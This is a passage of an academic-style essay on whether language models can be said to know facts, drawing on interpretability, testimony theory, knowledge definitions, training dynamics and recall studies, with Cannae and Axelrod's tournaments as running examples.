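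A better reply for an interpretationist is to include the role in the prediction. To play a patriot convincingly, the model has to explain away the Roman dead and dismiss reports of Hannibal's triumph, and it can only write those lines well if it has the real result to work from. The same information then guides both the honest answer and the lie. The many personas are therefore no obstacle if knowing requires only stable information that guides behaviour, but they remain one, at least for a base model, if knowing requires someone who is committed to the claim. The reply also assumes that the model uses the same stored information in different roles, and whether it does is partly a question about its internal workings.

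### What researchers find inside the model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, to argue that models can understand to varying degrees. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised cases with a procedure that generates them.

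Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a *feature* for the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature is a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. The bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The model's description of itself had changed, but it still described the bridge's colour, towers and cables correctly. This is what you'd expect if models stored facts separately from roles, though one case can't show that they generally do.

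Beckmann and Queloz also explain how a model could store a fact such as the Golden Gate Bridge's location. Within one layer, a first set of weights combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a feature for the bridge. A filter passes this feature on only if it is strong enough. A second set of weights converts it into a mixture of associated features, perhaps 0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss". The layer adds this mixture to the running representation, which the model later uses to predict the next token. In the same way, "Axelrod", "first" and "tournament" could combine into one feature that brings up "Tit for Tat", whether the model is answering a quiz question or writing dialogue for a liar. This account is idealised, since real features overlap and share neurons, but intervention experiments support the general account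 of where recall happens.

For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz discuss a model trained on Othello moves. Researchers read its internal board with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. A linear probe computes **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of activations and the probe learns **w** and *b* from labelled examples. A positive score means that the feature is present. Linear probes did badly at identifying discs as black or white, but were almost perfect at identifying them as "mine" or "yours". Researchers also withheld one opening, which accounted for a quarter of the game tree, from the model's training. The model still chose legal moves in games that followed that opening, so it hadn't simply memorised games. Near the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on the board and more on shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model may track a situation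 at one moment and use a crude rule of thumb at the next.

Principled understanding matters for general results, which a person can either memorise or work out. The evidence here comes from a very small model trained only on addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 13. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on new ones too. It had learned to treat each number *a* as an angle, *a*/113 of a full circle, and to combine the angles with formulas such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Because angles repeat after a full circle, this method accounts for the remainder. The result shows that training on examples can produce a general method, but not whether a large model that states that both players defect throughout a 200-move game has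 worked this out or is repeating it.

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding such a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a thought. Suppose that a circuit in an image classifier responds most strongly to a pattern that looks to us like a dog's snout. We call the pattern a snout, but something more is needed to make the circuit about snouts. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

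Beckmann and Queloz answer this by requiring that a feature play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, which is why the experiment with the bridge feature matters to them. They also cite the view that training gives a feature a function by selecting it for its effects, so activating it for the wrong thing counts as an error. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings about mechanisms might reveal thoughts when combined with further philosophical argument, and this argument about function looks like the right kind. It would help them too, because a stored fact that persists from one role to another is the stable state that their toy model of belief lacks.

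### What a reader needs from her sources

Even if the model believes that Hannibal won, on most accounts it knows this only if it is also entitled to the belief. Philosophers of testimony have worked out in detail what entitles a hearer or reader to a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides these philosophers into followers of Hume and followers of Reid.

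Reductionists follow Hume in requiring evidence that a source is reliable, and add that this evidence must not rest ultimately on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated *defeater*, meaning a reason to think that the report is false or probably false. Global reductionists want reasons for trusting testimony in general, and local reductionists want reasons for trusting this speaker on this occasion. A historian has some evidence of this kind, because she has spent her life comparing what people told her with what she saw and has some idea of when they lie.

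A base model can't do this. It can work out some things for itself, such as whether the scores in a table add up, but its other reasons for trusting a text come from other texts. A chatbot that can run code is in a better position for some contests. It could rerun Axelrod's second tournament and so gain a reason to trust his report that isn't itself testimony, but it can't rerun the battle of Cannae.

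But the reductionist standard may be too strict, even for people. Three-year-olds have hardly checked their parents' reliability, yet they seem to learn from what their parents tell them. A traveller in a new country seems justified in believing a stranger who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. If such people count as knowing, a model's failure to meet the reductionist standard doesn't show that it lacks knowledge.

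Anti-reductionists, who follow Reid, require only that the hearer have no defeater, or reason to doubt the testimony. A model would meet this standard easily, perhaps too easily, since a hearer who never noticed a reason for doubt would be justified in believing everything. Critics give the example of someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, containing a report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it. Some anti-reductionists therefore also require the hearer to watch for signs that something is wrong.

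Models may have some of this vigilance. Cappelen and Dever point out that a model rejects many claims in its training data. Many people deny the Moon landings online, for example, and chatbots generally contradict them. But the model may only be following the majority of its sources, or raters may have marked down the false answer in post-training. Neither would help much with an error that many writers had copied and no rater had noticed.

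The account so far treats training as telling the model things, which Cappelen and Dever themselves consider too simple. A model doesn't understand English when its training starts, so at first the text can't tell it anything. It also knows things that were never in the text. They accept the description only for cases such as when a user tells ChatGPT the colour of her car and later asks about it. Their objection is weaker for the later part of pretraining, when the model handles English well.

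In place of testimony, they tentatively suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence for the model. They compare this to grammar. Long exposure to a language lets you sense that a string of words is ungrammatical before you can say why, and linguists treat that sense as evidence. The comparison is flawed for battles. Usage largely determines what is grammatical, so a sense formed by exposure to it will mostly be right. But what people write about Cannae doesn't determine who won, so the model's inclination is good evidence about the battle only if its sources were accurate.

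A reliabilist can accept that and still credit the model with knowledge if its sources are usually accurate, since she doesn't need the model to have reasons for trusting Polybius. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that models may transmit human knowledge reliably but denies that they can justify it, since they can't reflect on how they learned it and would reproduce the errors of bad sources. Historians can justify what they know in this way and models may not be able to, but most people who know from school that Hannibal won can't either. A chatbot can give a good account of the ancient sources if asked, and Cappelen and Dever count such replies as justification, though they admit that the reasons a model gives may have played no part in producing its answer.

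The most important difference between a model and a historian may be how each can respond to new evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes two ways facts can influence a model's output. A model has *derivative answerability* when it inherits corrections from the work it was trained on, such as those historians have made to one another's accounts of Cannae over centuries. *Live answerability* requires a route by which a newly discovered error can affect the output now, such as a search engine or a program the model can run. Without such a route, a model that finished training before Knight and colleagues found the bug in Champion cannot take account of it, while a historian of the tournaments can read their paper.

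In reply to a similar worry, Cappelen and Dever argue that someone who has only testimony can still resolve doubts about one report by getting others. That requires the other reports to reach her. A historian stranded without a library would still know who won at Cannae. She would only have lost a way to find out if she was wrong. That loss hardly matters for a result as settled as Cannae, but it matters a good deal for the ranking by strength of the entries in Axelrod's tournaments, which researchers were still revising in 2025.

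### Giving testimony and answering for it

Much of the philosophical writing on AI and testimony asks whether a chatbot can give testimony, not whether it can learn from it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, explains that most theories say it cannot give testimony because they assume that someone who testifies intends to do so, can be judged as a rational and responsible person, and can be trusted in the sense in which trust can be betrayed. Freiman agrees that machines meet none of these conditions and proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge from AI-testimony when an AI generates a true statement without another human being directly involved, and she receives it much as she would a human's statement.

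An AI can meet this definition without knowing anything. Freiman's driver learns from a navigation system's voice that road 31 is closed, and a student could learn from a chatbot who won at Cannae in the same way, even if Goddu and colleagues are right that the chatbot is only a tool. Conversely, a monk who reads Livy under a vow of silence knows who won at Cannae but gives no testimony about it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises Freiman for inventing a concept that does little to settle when people should rely on an AI. Bell would rather reason about AIs as if they were human witnesses, while keeping track of the differences. Bell presumes that current AIs have no mental states, so this proposal doesn't imply that they know anything either.

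The distinction helps answer the objection that a model can't know who won because nobody can hold it to account. A historian who wrote that Rome won at Cannae would have to defend the claim or withdraw it, and her reputation would suffer. Freiman quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg as saying that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Freiman adds that with AI the responsibility is spread over many people. This is a reason to deny that a model testifies, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that very young children can transmit knowledge even though people don't blame them for being uncooperative speakers. A four-year-old who says that her brother's team lost, for example, may well know that it did.

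Accountability might still matter indirectly, by making people careful. Freiman cites the historian Steven Shapin, who found that scientists in seventeenth-century England relied on the word of gentlemen, partly because gentlemen were free of the economic pressures that might lead others to lie. A model has no reputation to lose, but its developers do, and so did many of the people who wrote its training text. Their care makes the model more likely to be right about Cannae, where a mistake would be embarrassing and easy to spot, but it helps much less with obscure results, such as which program came 40th in Axelrod's second tournament.

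## The view that it has one kind of knowledge and lacks another

Some researchers think the question has no single answer, because people use "know" in different senses. On their view, a model could know that Tit for Tat won Axelrod's first tournament in one sense but not in another.

### Abilities and world models

In *From task structures to world models*, the article Goddu and colleagues were replying to, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which a system has because of what it can do. A model has instrumental knowledge of a truth if it can produce that truth in answer to an ordinary prompt and can also handle a wide range of other tasks. Yildirim and Paul contrast this with *worldly knowledge*, which they think people ordinarily have. Someone has worldly knowledge of a fact only if the fact is about things in the real world and she uses her world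 model to grasp it. A world model, in their strict sense, must preserve the structure of what it represents, including what causes what, whether it represents a falling object, a route through a town or a person with beliefs and desires.

Researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten tries. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it gave the wrong answer in eight tries out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 had inferred that its task was to compare the plausibility of two phrases, and judged this by how often words like these occur together in text, a method that works for common phrases but fails for rare ones. Someone who pictured the objects wouldn't be confused by a synonym. This is one pair of prompts and an old model, so it reveals little about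 current models, but it does show that a model can behave as if it has one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other.

Instrumental knowledge is more than a record of which words go together. To predict the text after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a model has to predict that a summary comes next, and then predict its words. Yildirim and Paul think that pretraining supplies much of this ability. One of their reasons is that later training adjusts only a model's output stages, which conflicts with Lin's point that post-training changes the same weights as pretraining. Their better reason is that a base model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

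Yildirim and Paul also explain how predicting text might lead to worldly knowledge. A model has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress it, and one way to compress a record is to recover the process that produced it. For example, in one round of Axelrod's first tournament, Tit for Tat made 3,000 moves, 200 against each of fifteen programs including itself. Someone who knows its rule can regenerate all of them from the opponents' moves. But there are many ways to compress a text, and Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models do it this way.

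Their best evidence of worldly knowledge is the Othello model's internal board, but they give several reasons not to expect the same from models trained on ordinary text. The Othello model had more than a million training examples for one small game, and every square on the board had its own token. Nobody knows whether the internet covers larger subjects so densely, and most things people write about don't divide up so neatly. They also cite a study that compared language models' representations of colours with how similar the colours look to people. The correlation was only about 0.2, although colour has a simple structure and people write about it a lot. They expect larger models to do better, but think that in most realistic settings a model's worldly knowledge will be partial.

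Proponents of this view suggest that a model acquires about as much worldly knowledge as it needs for the predictions that come up often in training. Detailed world models take a lot of computation to run, and a rough one is often enough. You can tell whether spilled water will run left or right without working out the path of each trickle. For Axelrod's tournaments, this suggests that a model will do well on questions about who won and how Tit for Tat responds to a defection, since writers often repeat both. It will probably do worse on what TESTER does on the seventh move against an opponent who retaliated late, which hardly anyone has discussed.

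The distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge is most useful for conditional predictions, and its implications for other kinds of knowledge are less clear. A quiz contestant who remembers only that Tit for Tat won has little of a world model with which to understand that fact. On a strict reading she has only instrumental knowledge, yet most people would readily say she knows who won. The distinction fits general results even less well. The result that both players defect throughout a game of known length is about payoffs and rules, which may not count as real-world content at all, so even a person who proved it might not have worldly knowledge of it.

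The researchers generated the Othello model's training games by choosing legal moves at random, so nothing in those games distinguished strong moves from weak ones. The model could therefore represent the board accurately without having learned how to win. A program that used the same representation to search ahead might still play quite well.

The name "instrumental knowledge" has also drawn an objection from Goddu and colleagues, who say the term normally refers to what people and animals learn from the results of their own actions. In that sense, DOWNING comes closer to having it than a base model does. Freire and colleagues think Yildirim and Paul coined the term to keep readers from confusing a model's abilities with human mental states. If so, a term with no established meaning in psychology would have been safer.

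### One stored fact or many memorised sentences

Two models could give identical answers about who won the tournament for different reasons. One might have memorised a separate response to each phrasing of the question, while the other might have stored the fact once and used it every time. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that the second model would have *tacit knowledge*, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

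Davies's notion of tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because it looks up a written rule in a database. A system that merely conforms to a rule produces outputs that match it. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, so conformity to a rule tells us little about what the network is doing. Tacit knowledge requires the rule to describe something inside the system that causes its behaviour, even if the rule isn't written down there.

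Davies sets three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs mean something. Budding thinks that models satisfy this easily, since their inputs and outputs are words.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", produces all of them. One mechanism should be at work whenever the model puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, however the prompt is worded.
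- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with related meanings share some internal property that sends them to the same mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may have no property in common. Budding replies that the property need only be similar across inputs. Language models turn words into lists of numbers and give similar lists to words with similar meanings, and she thinks this is enough to send related inputs down the same path.

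That may be too generous, because the similarity comes from the contexts in which words appear, and "won" and "lost" appear in much the same contexts. A model that relied on this similarity alone to choose a mechanism for each input might treat the winner of a tournament like the loser. Budding's case therefore rests mainly on causal systematicity, for which she has experimental evidence.

The evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who tried to find where a model stores facts and then change one. They disrupted the model's internal activations until it no longer correctly completed a sentence about, for example, the Eiffel Tower, then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where a pattern standing for the subject (the key, *k*) seemed to bring up its properties (the value, *v*). They then calculated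 a new pair (*k*\*, *v*\*) that linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and replaced the old pair with it at the last token of the name, "Tower".

Meng and colleagues edited a fact in a language model and found that its answers to most paraphrases changed too, while most of its answers about unrelated things stayed the same. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the edit should have changed its answer to only one wording. After a similar edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding calls this preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

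But Budding also reports that when other researchers repeated the work, edits in different layers succeeded about as well as edits where the fact was supposed to be. She takes this to mean that the method may not find the right location, or that models spread a fact over several layers. A less favourable possibility is that an edit works by adding a strong new association that overrides whatever was there before. The experiment would then show that one change can control many answers, but not that the model had stored the original fact only once.

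Even if the evidence holds up, tacit knowledge of this kind isn't knowledge in the ordinary sense. The edited model has the same sort of mechanism for "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which nobody can know because it is false. Budding doesn't claim that the two are the same. She notes that critics refuse to call such states knowledge or belief, because a system may have them without the concepts needed to state them, and may use them only in narrow circumstances. She sets that dispute aside and uses Davies's conditions to explain behaviour.

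Tacit knowledge can cover more than past outcomes. "Tit for Tat copies the other player's last move" is the sort of rule that Davies had in mind. A model has tacit knowledge of it if one mechanism produces its predictions for every history that ends in a defection, whether the prompt describes two programs, two firms or two armies. The same test applies to general results. A model that had only memorised the argument for a 200-move game would not use the same mechanism to answer a question about a 30-move game, so it would not have tacit knowledge of the general result.

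### Five definitions applied to one result

In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues take five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and restate each as a condition on a language model. They count a model as believing a claim when it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. High probability alone isn't enough, since a model may give that to any grammatical sentence. They also define a stronger kind of belief, which requires the model's beliefs to fit together. A model believes *p* in this stronger sense if:

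1. it believes *p*;
2. for every *q* such that *p* ⇒ *q*, it believes *q*;
3. there is no *q* that it believes such that *q* ⇒ ¬*p*.

For a model to know that Tit for Tat won Axelrod's first tournament, every definition except the one based on Williamson would require, among other things, that Tit for Tat did win.

| Definition, and the philosopher it comes from | What the model would need |
|---|---|
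| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | Belief in the stronger sense. It must accept whatever follows, such as that JOSS did not win, and believe nothing that conflicts with the result. |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | Belief, plus a rationale. It might cite Axelrod's report, or show from the score table that Tit for Tat had the highest total. |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | The result must be in the model's store of known facts. On the loosest reading, it only has to state the result. |
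| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | Belief that comes only from aiming at the truth. Naming Tit for Tat because it is the most famous program would not count. |
| Correct prediction (J. L. Austin) | Belief that probably brings other relevant truths with it, such as that the winner cooperated on its first move. |

The same model can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Fierro and colleagues asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore failed the true-belief definition for "platypuses are mammals". It met the justified-true-belief definition because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also met the correct-prediction definition, since mammals mostly don't lay eggs.

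The failure may show a flaw in the formal definition more than in Llama. In the passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, Sartwell says that nobody can hold a belief without holding some related ones. Their definition requires believing everything that follows from it. By that standard, you couldn't know the rules of chess without also believing the truth about whether White can force a win, which nobody has worked out. The correct-prediction definition avoids this problem by requiring only most of the relevant consequences.

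Two of the other definitions also differ from the views usually associated with their philosophers. Williamson holds that a person can know only what is true, but a model could have a falsehood in its store of "known" facts. Nozick is best known for a further requirement, that the person would not have believed the claim had it been false. A model may meet this requirement rather well. If another program had won, Axelrod would have named it, later writers would have copied him, and the model would presumably name that program now. For a minor placing that one author reported and nobody repeated, it is less clear that a different result would have changed the model's answer.

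The strict definition is again too demanding for general results, because it treats anyone who has missed a consequence of the rules as not knowing the rules. The correct-prediction definition is the most informative for conditional predictions, though much depends on what counts as relevant. Fierro and colleagues allow relevance to a task as well as to the fact itself. If the task is to play against Tit for Tat, a model that states the program's rule but expects it to forgive a defection doesn't know the rule. None of the five definitions covers playing well, because Fierro and colleagues deal only with knowing that something is true and leave aside knowing how to do something.

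### How philosophers and computer scientists answered

Fierro and colleagues also sent a short survey to mailing lists and to contacts at other universities. They received 105 responses, from about 53 philosophers, 38 computer scientists and a few others. The respondents read a made-up story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA evidence to prove that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about what it takes to know this, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

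| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The two groups differed more sharply about models. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists ruled out knowledge in non-humans generally, but that question also covered animals.

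These are small groups of volunteers, and the 11% is only about six philosophers. The wording also caused problems. The true-belief statement omitted the requirement that beliefs fit together, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the correct-prediction statement put people off. Respondents also rated what it takes to know something about *Hamlet*, with no mention of a machine.

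Fierro and colleagues' figures only partly support their explanation that the groups disagree about models because they define knowledge slightly differently. The groups did differ over true belief and over correct prediction, the definition that Fierro and colleagues consider closer to how researchers currently test models. But they gave similar support to intellectual virtue, which did best among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists, and still gave very different answers about models. Perhaps they disagree about whether a model can aim at the truth, or about what goes on inside one. To find out whether definitions explain the gap, you would need to check whether the individuals who prefer an undemanding definition are the ones who credit models with knowledge, which percentages for whole groups can't show.

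### Whether the divisions settle anything

Suppose a model names Tit for Tat however the question is worded, and a single edit changes all its answers together. Goddu and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the model knows who won, because they think it is a tool. Cappelen and Dever could accept it and say that of course the model knows. Saying that the model has instrumental or tacit knowledge would give neither side a reason to change its view. For past outcomes, then, dividing knowledge into kinds mostly restates the disagreement in new terms. The five definitions clarify what each side would have to show, but the two sides would still have to agree on which definition to use.

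The divisions are more useful when a model could have one kind of knowledge without the other and its behavior would show the difference. Yildirim and Paul's distinction implies that a model may predict Tit for Tat correctly when the strategy is called by its usual name, but make mistakes when the same rule has an unfamiliar name. Whether the model can still predict the strategy under the new name then matters more than whether to call the first ability "knowledge".

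Davies's conditions could also distinguish describing a strategy from using it. In his account, a system is causally systematic only relative to a pattern of inputs and outputs. A model might use one mechanism for everything it writes about Tit for Tat and another to choose its own moves. It would then have tacit knowledge of the rule in its writing but not in its play, and an edit that changed what it writes about the strategy would not change its moves.

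## Whether training on text counts as reading

Anyone who compares a model to a historian assumes that both have read about the contest. Training on a page differs from reading it at nearly every step, although people casually say that a model has "read" Axelrod's reports. Some of these differences affect what the model can later be said to know.

### What happens to a page

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The winner was Tit for Tat". A person reading the page already knows how to read, and is probably reading to find something out. She works out what the sentence claims, decides whether to believe it and connects it with other things she knows. After seeing the sentence once, she knows who won. A month later she may have forgotten the wording but still remember the winner, and perhaps which book it was in.

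In pretraining, a program runs the model on the page's tokens, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_T, and calculates the loss, which is the average of the penalties −log *p* for all of them:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, *L*, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. It then moves on to other text, and the model doesn't keep a copy of the page.

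The formula gives every token the same weight. If the model gave "Tit" a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the sum, but "for" and "Tat" add almost nothing, because they are easy to predict after "Tit". So the one fact a reader would take from the sentence affects the loss mainly through a single token, and the rest of the adjustment reflects how English sentences are usually written. The adjustment towards the right token is proportional to 1 − *p*, so a page that repeats what the model already predicts changes it little, just as a reader learns little from a page that repeats what they already know.

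Training has no step that corresponds to deciding whether to believe a page, so if a page names the wrong winner, only training on other pages could counteract the error.

### Text in the prompt

The word "reading" is easier to defend when the page is in the prompt. The weights stay fixed, and the model can draw on the whole page at every step of its answer. It can use a fact that appears only once, quote the sentence that stated it and compare that sentence with another page in the same prompt. This is much like a person answering questions with the book open. Bender and Koller would deny that the model understands the page, whether it appeared in the prompt or in training.

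A model also treats a claim differently depending on whether the claim appeared in its instructions or in its training documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the instructions that come before a conversation. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with such a fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from its instructions. Versions of the model trained on documents that assumed the same fact presented it as something they knew.

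Training can weaken the habit of naming the source, however. Sutradhar and Roger trained another version of the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact placed before its document in a marked part of the prompt. They then gave it new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on ten thousand facts. A model can therefore keep track of the source of text in its prompt, but whether it does depends on its training.

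### How often a fact has to appear

A single mention of a fact in training is usually not enough for a model to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date and a university. They counted one exposure each time the training text stated a fact, in any wording. They measured storage in bits, so storing which of 300 universities a person attended takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100.

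At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together, so a large model should have room for the full finishing orders of both of Axelrod's tournaments. But it may still not learn them if they appear in only a few documents.

These figures are averages over many facts, so a model may recall a particular fact after 99 exposures or fail to recall one after 1,000. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as improving with the number of exposures, rather than looking for a threshold. Models can also forget facts they have learned. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a model with about a billion weights that researchers tested every 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training, and it recalled facts better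 when they appeared more often in the training data.

Junk in the training data also makes rare facts harder for models to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to each fact, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Marking the useful text, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia page, cut the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. The models learned which marker to favour without being told. The facts were all invented, so the models can't have been picking out the true ones, even if this looks a little like learning which sources to trust. Models might likewise favour a website that consistently repeated the same wrong results.

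For models trained on real text, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked 8,913 references. They scored each one from 0 to 1 for whether it was accurate and relevant. For the 16 models whose sizes could be compared most directly, this formula accounted for 60% of the variation:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* + constant)

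Here *P* is the model's number of weights, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model therefore has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic that is ten times rarer. Smith and colleagues suggest that facts share space inside a model and interfere with one another, so a fact with a weak signal gets lost in the noise. A larger model has less noise, and a more frequent fact has a stronger signal.

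Even the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years. When a model retains little of a literature, it may fill the gap with whatever appeared most often in its training data.

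A model may also have stored a fact that it can't recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, and either let it continue or asked about the fact that came next. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by the first test, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them unless they first wrote out intermediate steps. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from little-visited pages as from popular ones (94.5% and 99.5%), but it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from little-visited pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones.

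People have this trouble too, and Calderon and colleagues compare it to having a name on the tip of your tongue. But a fact on a little-visited Wikipedia page is still fairly well published, so finding that models have stored such facts is weak evidence that they have stored nearly everything, including placings that appear only in an old journal.

### What models remember about journal articles

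Contests such as Axelrod's reach the public through journal articles, so it matters what a model retains from those articles. In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles published in 2021. He asked it to guess each article's journal, year, first author's institution and number of citations without searching the web, and most of its answers were wrong.

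| | Uncited articles | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Journal correct** | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| **Institution correct** | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| **Year correct** | 29.8% | 48.4% |

The model's most common answer for the institution in several groups of articles was the "University of XYZ". Even so, it had retained some information from its training. When Thelwall randomly reassigned its answers about institutions among the highly cited articles, accuracy fell from 13.6% to 1.2%. Some of the difference may come from guessing, since an article's topic suggests which institutions might have produced it.

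Thelwall had asked for guesses because the model often left answers blank when he told it to "report" the facts. It might otherwise have left some of its wrong answers blank. He also tested GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, on the uncited and highly cited articles. It named the right journal for only a small majority of the highly cited ones.

The best models in the study by Smith and colleagues scored between 0.76 and 0.85, well above Thelwall's results, but they chose which references to list and could stick to famous ones, while Thelwall chose the articles himself. The newer scores therefore show that large models know many references accurately, but not that one would recognise a given article.

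A human reader might also do badly on Thelwall's test, which mostly tests knowledge of where a finding came from. Many people could explain what Axelrod found but couldn't name the journal that published it. A poor score is therefore compatible with remembering the finding.

Losing track of a claim's source matters more when the source turns out to be unreliable. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to assess 217 studies that had been retracted or had other known problems, 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the problems, and it gave 190 of the studies high scores. Some of the retraction notices may not have been in the model's training data. But a notice would help only if training had linked it to the article, whereas a reader who remembers where she got a claim can make that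 link whenever she learns of the retraction.

### Asking the question the other way round

If you learn that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, you can normally say who directed that film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't reverse a fact in this way. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and for others the description came first. According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a question reversed the order of the training sentence, the right answer was no more likely than a random one.

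The loss formula suggests why, since training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but does not directly raise the probability of A after B. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama, which learns to predict the next token, got 0% on a reversal task on which GLM, a model with a different objective, got about 80%.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that training on the whole internet doesn't solve the problem. Many facts appear there in both orders, but most facts are rare. Writers have stated Tit for Tat's win in both orders, but a model might have seen only sentences like "John Maynard Smith's entry came 24th", and then fail when someone asks who came 24th.

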